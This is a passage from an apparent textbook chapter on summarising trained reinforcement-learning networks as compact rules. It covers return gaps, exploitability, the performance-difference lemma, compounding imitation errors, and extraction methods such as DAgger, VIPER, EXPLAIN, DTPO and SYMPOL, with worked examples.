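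The same bias can distort the network's side of the comparison. If a researcher picks the network with the highest test score from several training runs and reuses that score, the gap will look too large. Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar practice had reversed a published ranking of CURL and DER, two algorithms for learning Atari games quickly. The CURL results used a maximum over evaluation scores, while the DER results used the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by CURL's method, it scored far above the published CURL results.

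### Games with opponents

In a game against another player, the return gap depends on the opponent. A balanced rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random a third of the time. Every policy wins as often as it loses against this opponent, on average, so the rule "always rock" has no return gap, whatever network it summarises. This rule could easily come from recording a balanced network that happened to play rock 34 per cent of the time, then keeping only its most frequent move. But an opponent who knows the rule will play paper and win every round.

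Exploitability measures this weakness as the average amount that a fixed policy loses to the best possible opponent, called a best response, in a game where two perfect players would break even. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, "always rock" has an exploitability of 1 per round and balanced play has 0. A study should report exploitability for both the network and the rule alongside the return gap, because the network may be easy to exploit too.

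Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, tested policies against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds. "Always rock" lost by an average of 610 points, and by the full 1,000 against the program that beat it most heavily. Balanced play averaged zero, as expected. Its true exploitability is also zero, but it was measured at 9.31 points per match because the measurement took the highest of 43 noisy averages. The same selection bias inflates the score of the best of 20 rules.

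Finding the best response is impossible in practice for a large game such as full-scale poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) approximates it by training an opponent. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the return it learns to earn estimates the policy's exploitability. The estimate will usually be too low, because training may not find the best response.

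The method was checked on Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough to solve exactly. A network trained by a standard algorithm lost 0.72 per game to a nearly perfect player, but a best response would have won 2.39 per game against it, averaged over the two seats. The trained opponent won 93 per cent of that amount. Random play has an exploitability of 2.37, so training had made the network no harder to exploit than random play.

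Exploitability can also overstate a policy's weakness. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

The two-door game becomes a contest of this kind if the guard wants to catch the agent and knows its policy. From round 2 on, the guard's best response to both the network and the rounded rule is to change doors every round. The network then scores only when it departs from its usual choice, averaging 1.45 per episode, while the rounded rule averages 0.5 from its opening coin toss and gets nothing afterwards. The gap rises from −0.57 to 0.95. A policy that tossed a fair coin every round would still average 10.

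## Why a few wrong actions can cost most of the return

Running a rule shows how much return it loses, but not which of its actions cause the loss. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved an identity, now called the performance-difference lemma, that divides the loss among the rule's individual actions. It explains how a rule can agree with the network almost all the time and still earn almost no return.

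### Dividing the gap among actions

Consider an episode of *T* steps, numbered 0 to *T* − 1, with no discounting. Let *V*ₜ(*s*) and *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the values of a state and an action under the network, as before, but counted from step *t*. Both depend on *t* because a state is usually worth less when fewer steps remain. Then

return gap = Σ E[*V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) − *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], summed over *t* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1

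Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t* of an episode played using the rule, and E is the average over many such episodes.

Each term compares two ways of finishing an episode that the rule has played up to step *t*. If the network takes over immediately, the rest of the episode is worth *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). If the rule takes one more action first, the rest is worth *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The difference, *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) − *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), is the return lost through that one action, and it equals the negative of the action's advantage under the network.

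The proof takes a few lines. *Q*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the average of the reward at step *t* plus what the network would earn from the next state, *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*ₜ₊₁). Substituting this into the sum gives

Σ E[*V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) − *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *r*ₜ]

The *V* terms form a telescoping sum, *V*₀ − *V*₁ + *V*₁ − *V*₂ and so on, in which everything between the first and last terms cancels. The last *V* is zero because no reward can be earned after the final step. This leaves the average of *V*₀(*s*₀), which is the network's return, minus the average of the summed rewards, which is the rule's return.

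Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove it by having the rule play the first *t* steps and the network play the rest. At *t* = 0 the network plays the whole episode, and at *t* = *T* the rule does. Increasing *t* by one changes the average return by exactly one term of the sum.

The identity holds exactly, however good or bad the network is. In the two-door game, each round after the first is worth 0.77 to the network and 0.8 to the rule that always goes opposite the last sighting. The choice of door doesn't affect later rounds, so each of the 19 terms is −0.03, and they add up to the gap of −0.57 found earlier. Likewise, the power-grid tree that outscored its network must have taken better actions, on balance, than the network's usual ones in the states the tree reached.

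The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next or what the network does, including any memory the network keeps, but the rule doesn't need to use most of it.

### Critical states

A simple rule loses no return by choosing a different action from the network if both actions lead to the same expected return. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives the example of a trading agent. Prices barely move most of the time, so buying and not buying earn about the same. Large price changes come at a few moments, and the rule has to match the network at those moments to make most of the profit.

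A critical state is one in which the wrong action loses much of the remaining return. Bastani and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the agent earns nothing more once the pole hits the ground. In such a state, a single term of the sum can be as large as all the remaining return.

They also constructed the case mentioned earlier, in which the policy with fewer disagreements earns less. With their size parameter *k* set to 9, the agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 states, *s*₋₉ to *s*₉, and has *T* = 3(*k* + 1) = 30 steps. The right-hand end, *s*₉, gives a reward of *T* − α, which is 29.5 with α = 0.5. At *s*₋₈, one state short of the left-hand end, the action "down" leads to a reward of 30. The left-hand end gives no reward, and the agent can't turn back from either end. The best policy, which stands in for the network, moves left to *s*₋₈, goes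 down and earns 30.

| Rule | Own moves that match the best policy | Return | Return gap | Where it loses the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 | *s*₈ |
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 | 30 | *s*₋₈ |

The always-right rule disagrees with the best policy on each of its first nine moves. The first eight lose no return, because the best policy could still take over at *s*₈, walk back and collect the prize at step 25. The ninth yields 29.5 instead of 30, a loss of 0.5. The tenth move is at the end of the row, where only one action is available, so the two agree.

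The always-left rule matches the trained policy on the first eight moves. At *s*₋₈ it goes left instead of down, which loses all of the remaining return (*V* − *Q* = 30 − 0 = 30). Its last move matches the policy again, but by then there is no return left to gain.

Agreement ranks the rules in the wrong order because it counts every disagreement equally, whether it loses 0, 0.5 or 30 points. Measuring agreement only on the best policy's own nine moves would not help, since always-left matches eight of them and always-right matches none. The contrast is worse in a longer row. With *k* = 99, the always-left rule matches 99 of its 100 moves but loses all 300 points.

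### States that only the rule visits

The states in the identity come from episodes in which the rule is followed, and the factory example shows how much this matters. Discounting multiplies each term of the sum by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, these weights add up to 10 over all periods.

The rule "always keep" is wrong only when the machine is worn, and each such mistake lowers the return by 0.231, according to the network's values. The network replaces a worn machine immediately, so worn machines are rare in its records, with a total weight of 3.10. Under the rule, a machine that wears out is never replaced, so the total weight of worn machines rises to 8.18.

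| States taken from | Values taken from | Weight of worn periods | Cost of each mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's episodes | The network | 8.18 | 0.231 | 1.89 |
| The network's episodes | The rule | 3.10 | 0.609 | 1.89 |
| The network's episodes | The network | 3.10 | 0.231 | 0.72 |

The top line is the identity, and it gives the true gap. The middle line is also correct, because Kakade and Langford's lemma holds for any two policies, so they can swap roles. Each mistake loses more return by the rule's values than by the network's, because the rule will never replace the machine, whereas the network would replace it after a delay of one period.

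The bottom line is the estimate an engineer would get by taking both the states and the values from the network's records, and it misses more than half of the gap. Kakade and Langford call this problem a "measure mismatch". An average over the states one policy visits can be small even when the same average over another policy's states is large.

### How errors compound

Suppose an author fits a rule using only the states in the network's episodes, and the rule picks a different action in a share ε of them. Suppose also that the network is deterministic and that each step earns between 0 and 1. Given the same luck, the rule and the network go through identical states until their first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is at most ε*T*. After it, the rule may be in states that no record covers, and it can lose at most *T* points. The gap is therefore at most

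ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a bound of this kind grows with the square of the episode's length. The bound is tight in the worst case, where all the errors fall on the first step, because the rule then goes wrong there with probability ε*T* and can lose the entire return.

Errors spread evenly over the episode lose about half as much return. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step on a cliff road, where any mistake sends it over the edge. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this kind of case to explain the squared growth. The first mistake comes at step *t* (now counting from 1) with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the car loses the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 points. The table applies that formula to a rule with 99.9 per cent fidelity on the network's states, and compares the result with a flat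 road, where the car loses 1 point per mistake and keeps going.

| Steps in the episode | Points lost on the cliff road | Share of the network's return | Points lost on the flat road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 9% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 1.0 |

Doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss on the cliff road. The loss grows more slowly in very long episodes only because it can't exceed the whole return.

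### When the loss grows only in proportion to time

The flat road meets two conditions that Ross and colleagues set out. The error rate ε has to come from the states the rule itself visits, and no single wrong action may cost more than some amount *u* by the network's values. Each term of the identity is then at most *u* times the chance of a disagreement at that step, so

return gap ≤ *u*ε*T*

This bound is linear in *T* as long as *u* does not grow with the length of the episode, which is the case if the network could recover from any mistake within a few steps. On the cliff road *u* is as large as *T*, so the bound is ε*T*² again. Bastani and colleagues get a linear bound even with critical states by weighting each error by how much return it could lose, provided the rule is accurate in those states. Their VIPER algorithm uses such weights.

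Here the network must be able to recover from a mistake, but the rule need not. A rule that fails to recover keeps disagreeing with the network, and an error rate measured on the rule's own states already counts those disagreements. An author who has only the network's records must instead assume that the rule can recover by itself. This requirement follows from the lemma with the roles of the rule and the network swapped.

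A policy may not recover from a wrong action. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) injected errors into the actions of policies that had learned by imitation to plan several actions at a time. Replanning from the latest observation often stopped an error from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably. How an error spread also depended strongly on the state where it began.

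When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a rule almost never matches the network's action exactly, so ε is close to 1 and ε*T*² is useless. Researchers use the average size of the error instead, but the worst case is then more severe. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a small error can grow as 2ᵀ, or about a thousandfold in ten steps. In smoother tasks, small changes in state or action make only small changes to what follows. For these tasks, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that staying close to the best policy's actions on the states that policy visits limits the loss.

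### How tight the bounds are

Worst-case bounds are usually too loose to predict how much return a particular rule will lose. The power-grid tree disagreed with its network in 21.7 per cent of stressed states. At that error rate, the bound ε*T*² exceeds the largest possible loss after five steps, yet the tree's return was higher than the network's. Under this bound, a rule would need 99.99 per cent fidelity to guarantee a loss below 10 per cent over 1,000 steps.

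The bound *u*ε*T* is tighter for some rules than for others. In the row of 19 states, *u* is 30 for both rules, because going down from any state but *s*₋₈ ends the episode with nothing. The always-left rule has one disagreement, so the bound is 30, which equals the true loss. For the always-right rule, which has nine, the bound is 270 but the true loss is 0.5. The bound is so loose here because it counts every disagreement as if it lost as much return as the worst available action, which this rule never takes.

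Using the return lost by the action the rule actually takes avoids this. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which converts networks into programs made of logical rules, gives a bound of each kind. The sharper bound adds up the network's advantages only in states where the program and network disagree, which removes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. It is informative when the program's actions in those states are at least as good as the network's. In a key-and-door task, it gave a useful limit where the cruder bound could not.

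For decision trees, *RGMDT* (2024) bounds the return gap by how much action values differ among states at the same leaf. A tree takes the same action in all of those states, so it loses return when the best action differs among them.

Dispoto and colleagues use only the network's records. They take the estimate in the bottom line of the factory table and add a penalty for how far the rule's action probabilities are from the network's. The penalty makes the bound valid but very loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at least 450 if two deterministic policies differ in even one state, although no policy can earn more than 10. They use the formula as a target for fitting a rule, and it is more useful for that than as a guarantee.

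A different approach compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a result about choosing the maximum-likelihood policy from a list of *M* candidates, using *n* recorded episodes. If the network's own policy is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ

share of the maximum return lost ≤ √(2 ln(*M*/δ)/*n*)

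With a million candidates, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the limit is 5.8 per cent, whether an episode has 20 steps or 20,000. The limit doesn't grow with the square of episode length because the fit uses the probabilities of whole episodes, and a candidate that goes wrong in long episodes gives the recorded episodes a low probability.

However, a short flowchart can seldom reproduce the network exactly, so the network's policy is usually not among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the length of the episode then matters again. The maximum-likelihood choice can be worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to *T*, measured by squared distance between distributions of whole episodes. In the worst case, every method that adds up step-by-step losses has this problem, including setting a flowchart's probabilities to the observed frequencies. Maximum likelihood can also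 rule out a good candidate because of a single zero probability, as it did with the rounded rule in the two-door game. A method that avoids the growth with *T* exists, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

Recovering an expert's clean policy can be harder still when noise has corrupted the recorded actions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the guarantee for any method that uses only the recordings worsens exponentially with episode length.

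Experiments support the idea that a rule's limited form matters more than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies to imitate experts that had more information, then divided each policy's loss by the episode length and by the policy's error rate. For policies that learned only from the expert's states, this adjusted loss still rose strongly with episode length, a sign that errors compound. It rose less with DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, which adds the expert's choices in states the learner reaches. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with learners that could represent the expert, had found that length had little effect.

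More records of the network's actions would therefore not fix a rule that is too simple to copy it. Such a rule must make some mistakes, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner in this position has to act in the task itself to find out which of its mistakes lose a lot of return.

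## Extracting a compact rule by algorithm

Counting by hand works for a game with two doors, but researchers use algorithms for larger tasks. These algorithms differ mainly in which states they fit the rule to and how heavily they weight a mistake in each state.

### Copying the recorded actions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the network's record as a list of questions with known answers:

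1. Run the network for some episodes and save every state with the action it took.
2. Fit a rule that predicts the action from the state.

For decision trees, step 2 usually means CART, an algorithm from 1984. CART tries every yes-or-no question about a single feature and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches its size limit, and it never changes an earlier question.

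The record covers only states the network reaches, so a rule fitted this way can make the compounding errors described in the previous section.

### Labelling the states the rule reaches

DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, fills in the missing states by running the rule during the fitting:

1. Fit a first rule by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the rule and save the states it reaches.
3. Feed each of those states to the network and record the action it would have taken.
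4. Add these to all the earlier data, fit a new rule to the whole pool, and return to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives formulas for the general version, in which the network acts with probability β and the rule with probability 1 − β during data collection. The loop above sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a human supplied the correct actions, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods on both. It is well suited to summarising a trained network because the network can supply the actions to imitate far more quickly and cheaply than a person can.

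However, DAgger still counts every disagreement equally, which can lower the return of a rule that is too simple to copy the network. Suppose the rule has a single leaf, so it must take the same action in every period. With later periods discounted as before, the network keeps a good machine in 6.90 periods per episode and replaces a worn one in 3.10. Behaviour cloning picks the more frequent action and produces "always keep", which has a return gap of 1.89.

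DAgger then runs "always keep", which adds 1.82 good periods and 8.18 worn ones. "Replace" is now the majority label, by 11.28 to 8.72, so the next rule is "always replace", with a gap of 10.34. Episodes under that rule contain only good machines, which shifts the majority back to "keep". The rule keeps switching in later rounds, so the final rule depends on when the loop stops, unless the author also compares the rules by return.

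### Weighting states by what is at stake

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds a weight to each state:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), with the minimum taken over all actions *a*

The weight *w*(*s*) is the return lost by taking the worst available action once in state *s* and then following the network. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set from the pool, choosing states with probability proportional to *w*(*s*). A state with ten times the weight appears about ten times as often, so CART will use more of its splits to get that state right. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation.

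In the factory, the weights undo the damage:

| | Good machine | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network's action | Keep | Replace |
| Periods in the pool after two rounds | 8.72 | 11.28 |
| Weight of each period | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| Periods × weight | 9.02 | 2.61 |

VIPER therefore stays with "always keep", the better of the two rules.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21 points. Their network took the screen image as input and scored 21 in each of 50 games. The decision trees VIPER extracted from it used seven numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

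| Score reached | Return gap | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 1 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 0 | 769 | 7,967 |

A node is either a question or a leaf. Most of the perfect tree's nodes are needed only to gain the last point of return, so an author who wants people to read the rule might prefer the tree with 127 nodes, whose return is 1 point lower.

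In the same group's cart-pole task, a much smaller tree, with one question and two leaves, kept the pole up for all 200 steps, as the network did. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and still scored below the network, with 4,014 against 4,189.

A tree can have a gap of zero without copying everything the network does. The 31-node simplified-Pong tree mentioned earlier played perfectly in tests but lost from one starting position where the network did not. Lengthening the paddle fixed this, and the group found that adding a question at the top of the tree to catch the bad case also worked.

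VIPER's weighting is limited because it depends on the worst action in a state, not the action the rule takes there. In the row of 19 states described earlier, going "down" too early loses everything, so every state along the way has the same weight. Resampling therefore changes nothing, and VIPER would still choose the always-left rule, the worse of the two.

The weight also requires action values, which many networks don't supply. For a network that gives only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of *Q*. The most weight then goes to states where one action is far more probable than another. This is reasonable if mistakes in those states would lose a lot of return, but the gap in probability could be just as large where the choice hardly matters.

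### Working from a fixed set of records

DAgger and VIPER need access to the network and the task throughout. EXPLAIN, the method of Dispoto and colleagues, needs only one batch of recorded episodes, provided that each record includes the value of every action and not just the one taken. It starts from a lower bound on how the rule's return compares with the network's:

return of rule − return of network ≥ *A* − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × *D*²

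*A* is the average advantage of the rule's actions, measured with the network's values in the network's own states. *D* is the distance between the two sets of action probabilities in the state where they differ most. As the previous section explained, the bound is too loose to guarantee much, but its two terms suggest what to aim for when fitting a rule:

maximise: average advantage of the rule's actions − η × squared difference in action probabilities

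The advantage term penalises a disagreement by how much return it loses. The other term penalises any disagreement, even a harmless one, which keeps the rule close to the network. Dispoto and colleagues set η to 0.01 in one task and 0.001 in another, whereas the corresponding factor in the bound is 450 when γ is 0.9. Their method therefore keeps the form of the bound but gives return much more weight than the bound does.

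The rules are linear. For each action, a rule computes a weighted sum of the features, then converts the sums into probabilities. The rules were tested on a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which push the cart in almost the same way. Behaviour cloning penalises a rule for choosing action 12 when the network chose action 62, even if the two are equivalent. Adding the advantage term made such differences matter much less, and the rules' scores were higher on average and varied less between runs. In a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, small errors did little harm and cloning was enough.

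The most striking result came from a trading agent. The agent saw a limit order book, the list of offers to buy and sell an asset at each price, and at every step could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or do nothing. It was a collection of boosted decision trees and not a neural network, but equally hard to read. In the fitted linear rule, two weights stood out, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Dispoto and colleagues read them as a single comparison:

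- If buyers want more units at the best price than sellers are offering, bet on a rise.
- If sellers are offering more than buyers want, bet on a fall.

This makes sense, since an excess of buyers tends to push the price up. The paper describes the linear rule's profit as "satisfactory" next to the agent's and shows it in a graph, without giving figures. The graph is for the full linear rule, so it is less certain how much profit the bare comparison keeps. The simulation also had no transaction costs, which could easily wipe out the profit of a rule that trades so often.

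The trading task avoids the main danger of using a fixed set of records. The agent's trades do not move the historical prices it trades against, so the rule is applied to the same market states as the agent. In the factory, the rule's actions determine how often the machine is worn, so the same estimate fell short there.

### Rules that keep the probabilities

The trees above give one action per leaf. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, extract rules that keep the network's probabilities. They use a special kind of network with two layers. Units in one layer behave roughly like "and", combining conditions on the input, and units in the next behave roughly like "or", combining those results into a score for each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this network, or it can learn to imitate another network. Extraction then takes four steps:

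1. Remove every connection whose removal shifts no action probability by more than a set amount.
2. Replace each remaining weight in the "and" layer with −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit is plainly true or false.
3. Remove any connections that are no longer needed.
4. For each combination of true and false units, write a line giving the probability of every action.

The result is a program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities. One example comes from a corridor with three squares and a goal at the right-hand end. In the middle square, the controls are reversed, and the agent can see only whether there is a wall beside it. The extracted program has two lines:

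- If there is a wall on the left only, go right with probability 0.959 and left with probability 0.041.
- If there is no wall on either side, go left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

The second line covers both the middle square, where the agent has to press left, and the last square before the goal, where it has to press right. The agent cannot tell the two squares apart, so it has to guess. With these probabilities it reaches the goal in about 9.3 steps on average, compared with 9 for the best possible probabilities. Rounding the second line to "always left" would make the agent move back and forth between the two squares forever.

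Extraction was less successful in blackjack. The trained network lost an average of 0.068 of its stake per hand when it sampled its actions, and the extracted rules lost 0.099, a return gap of 0.031. The rules won 40.8 per cent of hands, compared with 42.2 per cent for the network. Baugh and colleagues also compared both with a standard textbook strategy and found that the network's preferred action differed from the textbook's in 20.0 per cent of states, and the rules' in 27.9 per cent.

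They traced the errors to step 2, where the weights lose their relative sizes. Their clearest example comes from another task, which uses a deterministic policy and where extraction rounds the weights in both layers. One action's score depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with weight 0.76 held, the two unmet conditions outweighed it and the action stayed off. After rounding, all three had a weight of 6, so any one of them could switch the action on, and the program selected two actions at once. This happened in one of the 26 runs that had learned the task. The other 25 produced programs that solved it in the fewest possible steps.

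Most of these networks were designed to be turned into rules. The exception was in a taxi game, where the special network imitated an ordinary one. The final rules for this game sometimes failed to deliver the passenger within the 200-step limit. When the simplified networks always took their top action, they failed from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

### Optimising the rule for return

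A small rule trained to imitate a network can waste capacity on choices that do not matter. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, show this in a grid of four squares with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one question and two leaves solves it by going right from the left-hand column and down from the right-hand column. At the goal, every action is equally good. But if the copied policy goes left there, it uses three actions, and the tree can hold only two. DAgger and VIPER found the best tree more often when the copied policy broke such ties at random than when it always picked the first action on its list.

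The alternative is to ignore the network's actions and search directly for the rule with the highest return. This is hard because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments to its weights, whereas a tree changes in discrete steps that can be large. For example, replacing the question at the top can send every state to a different leaf.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by refitting the whole tree each time. Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

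1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, using a neural network that predicts values.
3. Raise the target probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the others.
4. Fit a new tree to the targets, and keep it if it improves the training objective.

Every ten rounds, DTPO copies the tree, sets the copy to always take the most probable action at each leaf, and tests it. The best copy becomes the final rule. DTPO uses the value network only during training.

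They compared trees of up to 16 leaves with two kinds of network. Deep Q-networks learn the value of each action, and VIPER fitted its trees to these. PPO is a popular algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, and DTPO is based on it. Three of their 17 tasks show how the results depend on the method:

| Task | Deep Q-network | VIPER tree copied from it | PPO network | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
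| Crossing a hazardous 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 53.20 | 49.30 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Cart-pole | 305.57 | 367.10 | 492.62 | 493.75 |

On the 3D grid, the Q-network learned nothing useful, and the VIPER tree that imitated it also failed. The tree may still be quite an accurate summary of the Q-network, even though it is worthless as a controller. The DTPO tree is a much better controller, but it doesn't reveal that the Q-network failed. It isn't a summary of the PPO network either, although the two have similar scores, because DTPO never used that network's actions.

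*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly by small adjustments. SYMPOL stores each question in the tree as adjustable numbers. It rounds them to a definite yes-or-no question whenever the tree is used to choose an action, but ignores the rounding when working out how to adjust them. The tree that people read is therefore the one that earned the rewards during training, so no return is lost in conversion. Marton and colleagues call the loss from conversion "information loss". It also affects methods that train a "soft" tree, which blends several branches, and turn it into an ordinary tree at the end. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL's trees earned much more than other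 directly trained or converted trees on several control tasks, including a moon landing.

"No information loss" means only that the trained tree and the published tree are the same. A neural network trained on the same task might still get a higher return and act quite differently.

Direct optimisation can also fail on easy problems. In the four-square grid, Kohler, Akrour and Preux tried a method in which the learner has to test its position before it moves, and those tests become the tree. A standard learning algorithm found the best one-test tree in only 3 per cent of runs, but the same algorithm found the best policy in 50 per cent when it could see its position. The researchers attribute the failures to the hidden information, because the learner has to choose one action for all the states that share a leaf, and how good that action is depends on which of those states it tends to reach.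 They recommend imitation, or methods like DTPO and SYMPOL that fix the shape or size of the tree in advance.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a rule as ordinary text or code. Huber (2025), in *Toward approachable reinforcement learning*, had language models turn a trained policy into rules that a person could follow. The models did better with recorded episodes in tasks with little randomness, but better with the policy itself in very random tasks, probably because a few episodes then reflect luck more than the policy.

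Huber's rules describe a trained policy, but other work in 2026 had language models write rules for the task without one. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Python code describing the observations, actions and reward. The model wrote ten candidate policies, and the researchers ran them in the task. They then gave the model the best policy and its scores, and it wrote ten more. This procedure matched or beat the best standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in 15 of 19 tasks, usually with far less practice. It was weakest on simulated robots that need precise control of each joint.

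Only some of these programs are simple rules. In randomly generated mazes, the model wrote programs that estimate how each type of square behaves and then calculate a route at every step. A programmer could follow the code and still need to run it to know which way the agent will turn at a given square.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent revise its own programs over many rounds, using scores, logs and videos of failures. In the Atari game Breakout, an early program returned the ball reliably but scored only 387, because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. Moving the paddle slightly off target after a long spell without points raised the score to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further changes brought it to the maximum of 864.

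Each of these fixes is easy to understand, but the whole program is no longer a short rule. It detects the ball and paddle, predicts bounces, breaks loops and treats the end of the game differently. For a four-legged robot, Weng's agent ended up with a program that tests dozens of small variations in a simulator before every step. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long sequences of obstacles, the best program scored 400 by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves, barely reacting to the screen. Weng warns that a program that only grows will become impossible to maintain, and recommends regularly rewriting it more simply.

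### A summary or a new policy

Most of these methods can be seen as maximising some version of

return of the rule − λ × disagreement with the network

where λ sets how much the disagreement matters. With a very large λ, the result is the closest copy of the network that the rule's form allows. With λ at zero, the network drops out and only the task matters. EXPLAIN lies in between. VIPER also gives some weight to return, because it cares more about disagreements in states where a mistake could be expensive.

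Setting λ to zero removes a constraint, so it cannot lower the return of the best available rule, but it also removes the reason for the rule to resemble the network. For example, two networks might earn the same return on a symmetrical road, one by passing obstacles on the left and the other by passing them on the right. Their summaries should differ, but a rule optimised for return alone would be the same for both, and so would be wrong about at least one of them.

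*From Black Box to Executable Logic* contains both kinds of rule, because it first copies a network and then edits the copy. The task is to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with 16,944 reachable states. The method fits an ordered list of logical rules to the network's preferred action in every state. It then tries changes to the list and keeps only those that raise the exact return, which can be calculated because the task is small and fully known. The edited list reached the best possible return in all 15 runs. When the networks had stopped training early, the list had a higher return than every one of them, by 0.100 on average. The networks in this comparison sample their actions, so part of the improvement may come from removing randomness, as it did in the two-door game.

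The edited list is better to run, but the original list is better evidence about the network, because an accepted edit may correct either a mistake by the network or an error in how the original list copied it. To find out which, the researcher can check what the network does in the states where the edit changes the list's action. If the network already takes the new action, the edit improves the summary. If the network takes the old action, the edit corrects the network, and the researcher should record it as a fault in the network and leave it out of the summary.

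## Flowcharts written for people to follow

People make mistakes when they follow a rule, so they lose more return than a computer that follows it exactly. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) turned a policy into a flowchart and had people use it. They wanted to help people who overlook important information when they make decisions. Experts such as doctors already use flowcharts for this purpose, but good ones are difficult to design by hand. The paper's algorithm, AI-Interpret, generates the flowchart from examples of a good policy.

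### A task in which looking costs points

The experiments used a planning game called Mouselab. The player sees a map with six possible paths, each three steps long. Every location on the map hides a number of points, which may be negative. Before choosing a path and collecting its points, the player can click on as many locations as they like to reveal their numbers, but loses 1 point per click.

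The policy's state is the set of numbers revealed so far, and its actions are to reveal one more location or to stop. After stopping, the player takes the path that looks best, counting hidden locations as zero because that is their average.

The game has three versions, in which the numbers vary most in the last step of each path, most in the first step, or equally in all three steps. To see why it matters where a player looks, suppose each path ends in a different location worth −48, −24, 24 or 48 points with equal chance, and the values of earlier locations are too small to matter. A player who never looks earns 0 points on average. Revealing all six final locations earns an average of 37.0 after deducting points for the clicks. Revealing them one at a time and stopping at the first 48 takes 3.3 clicks on average and earns 39.7 after the same deduction per click.

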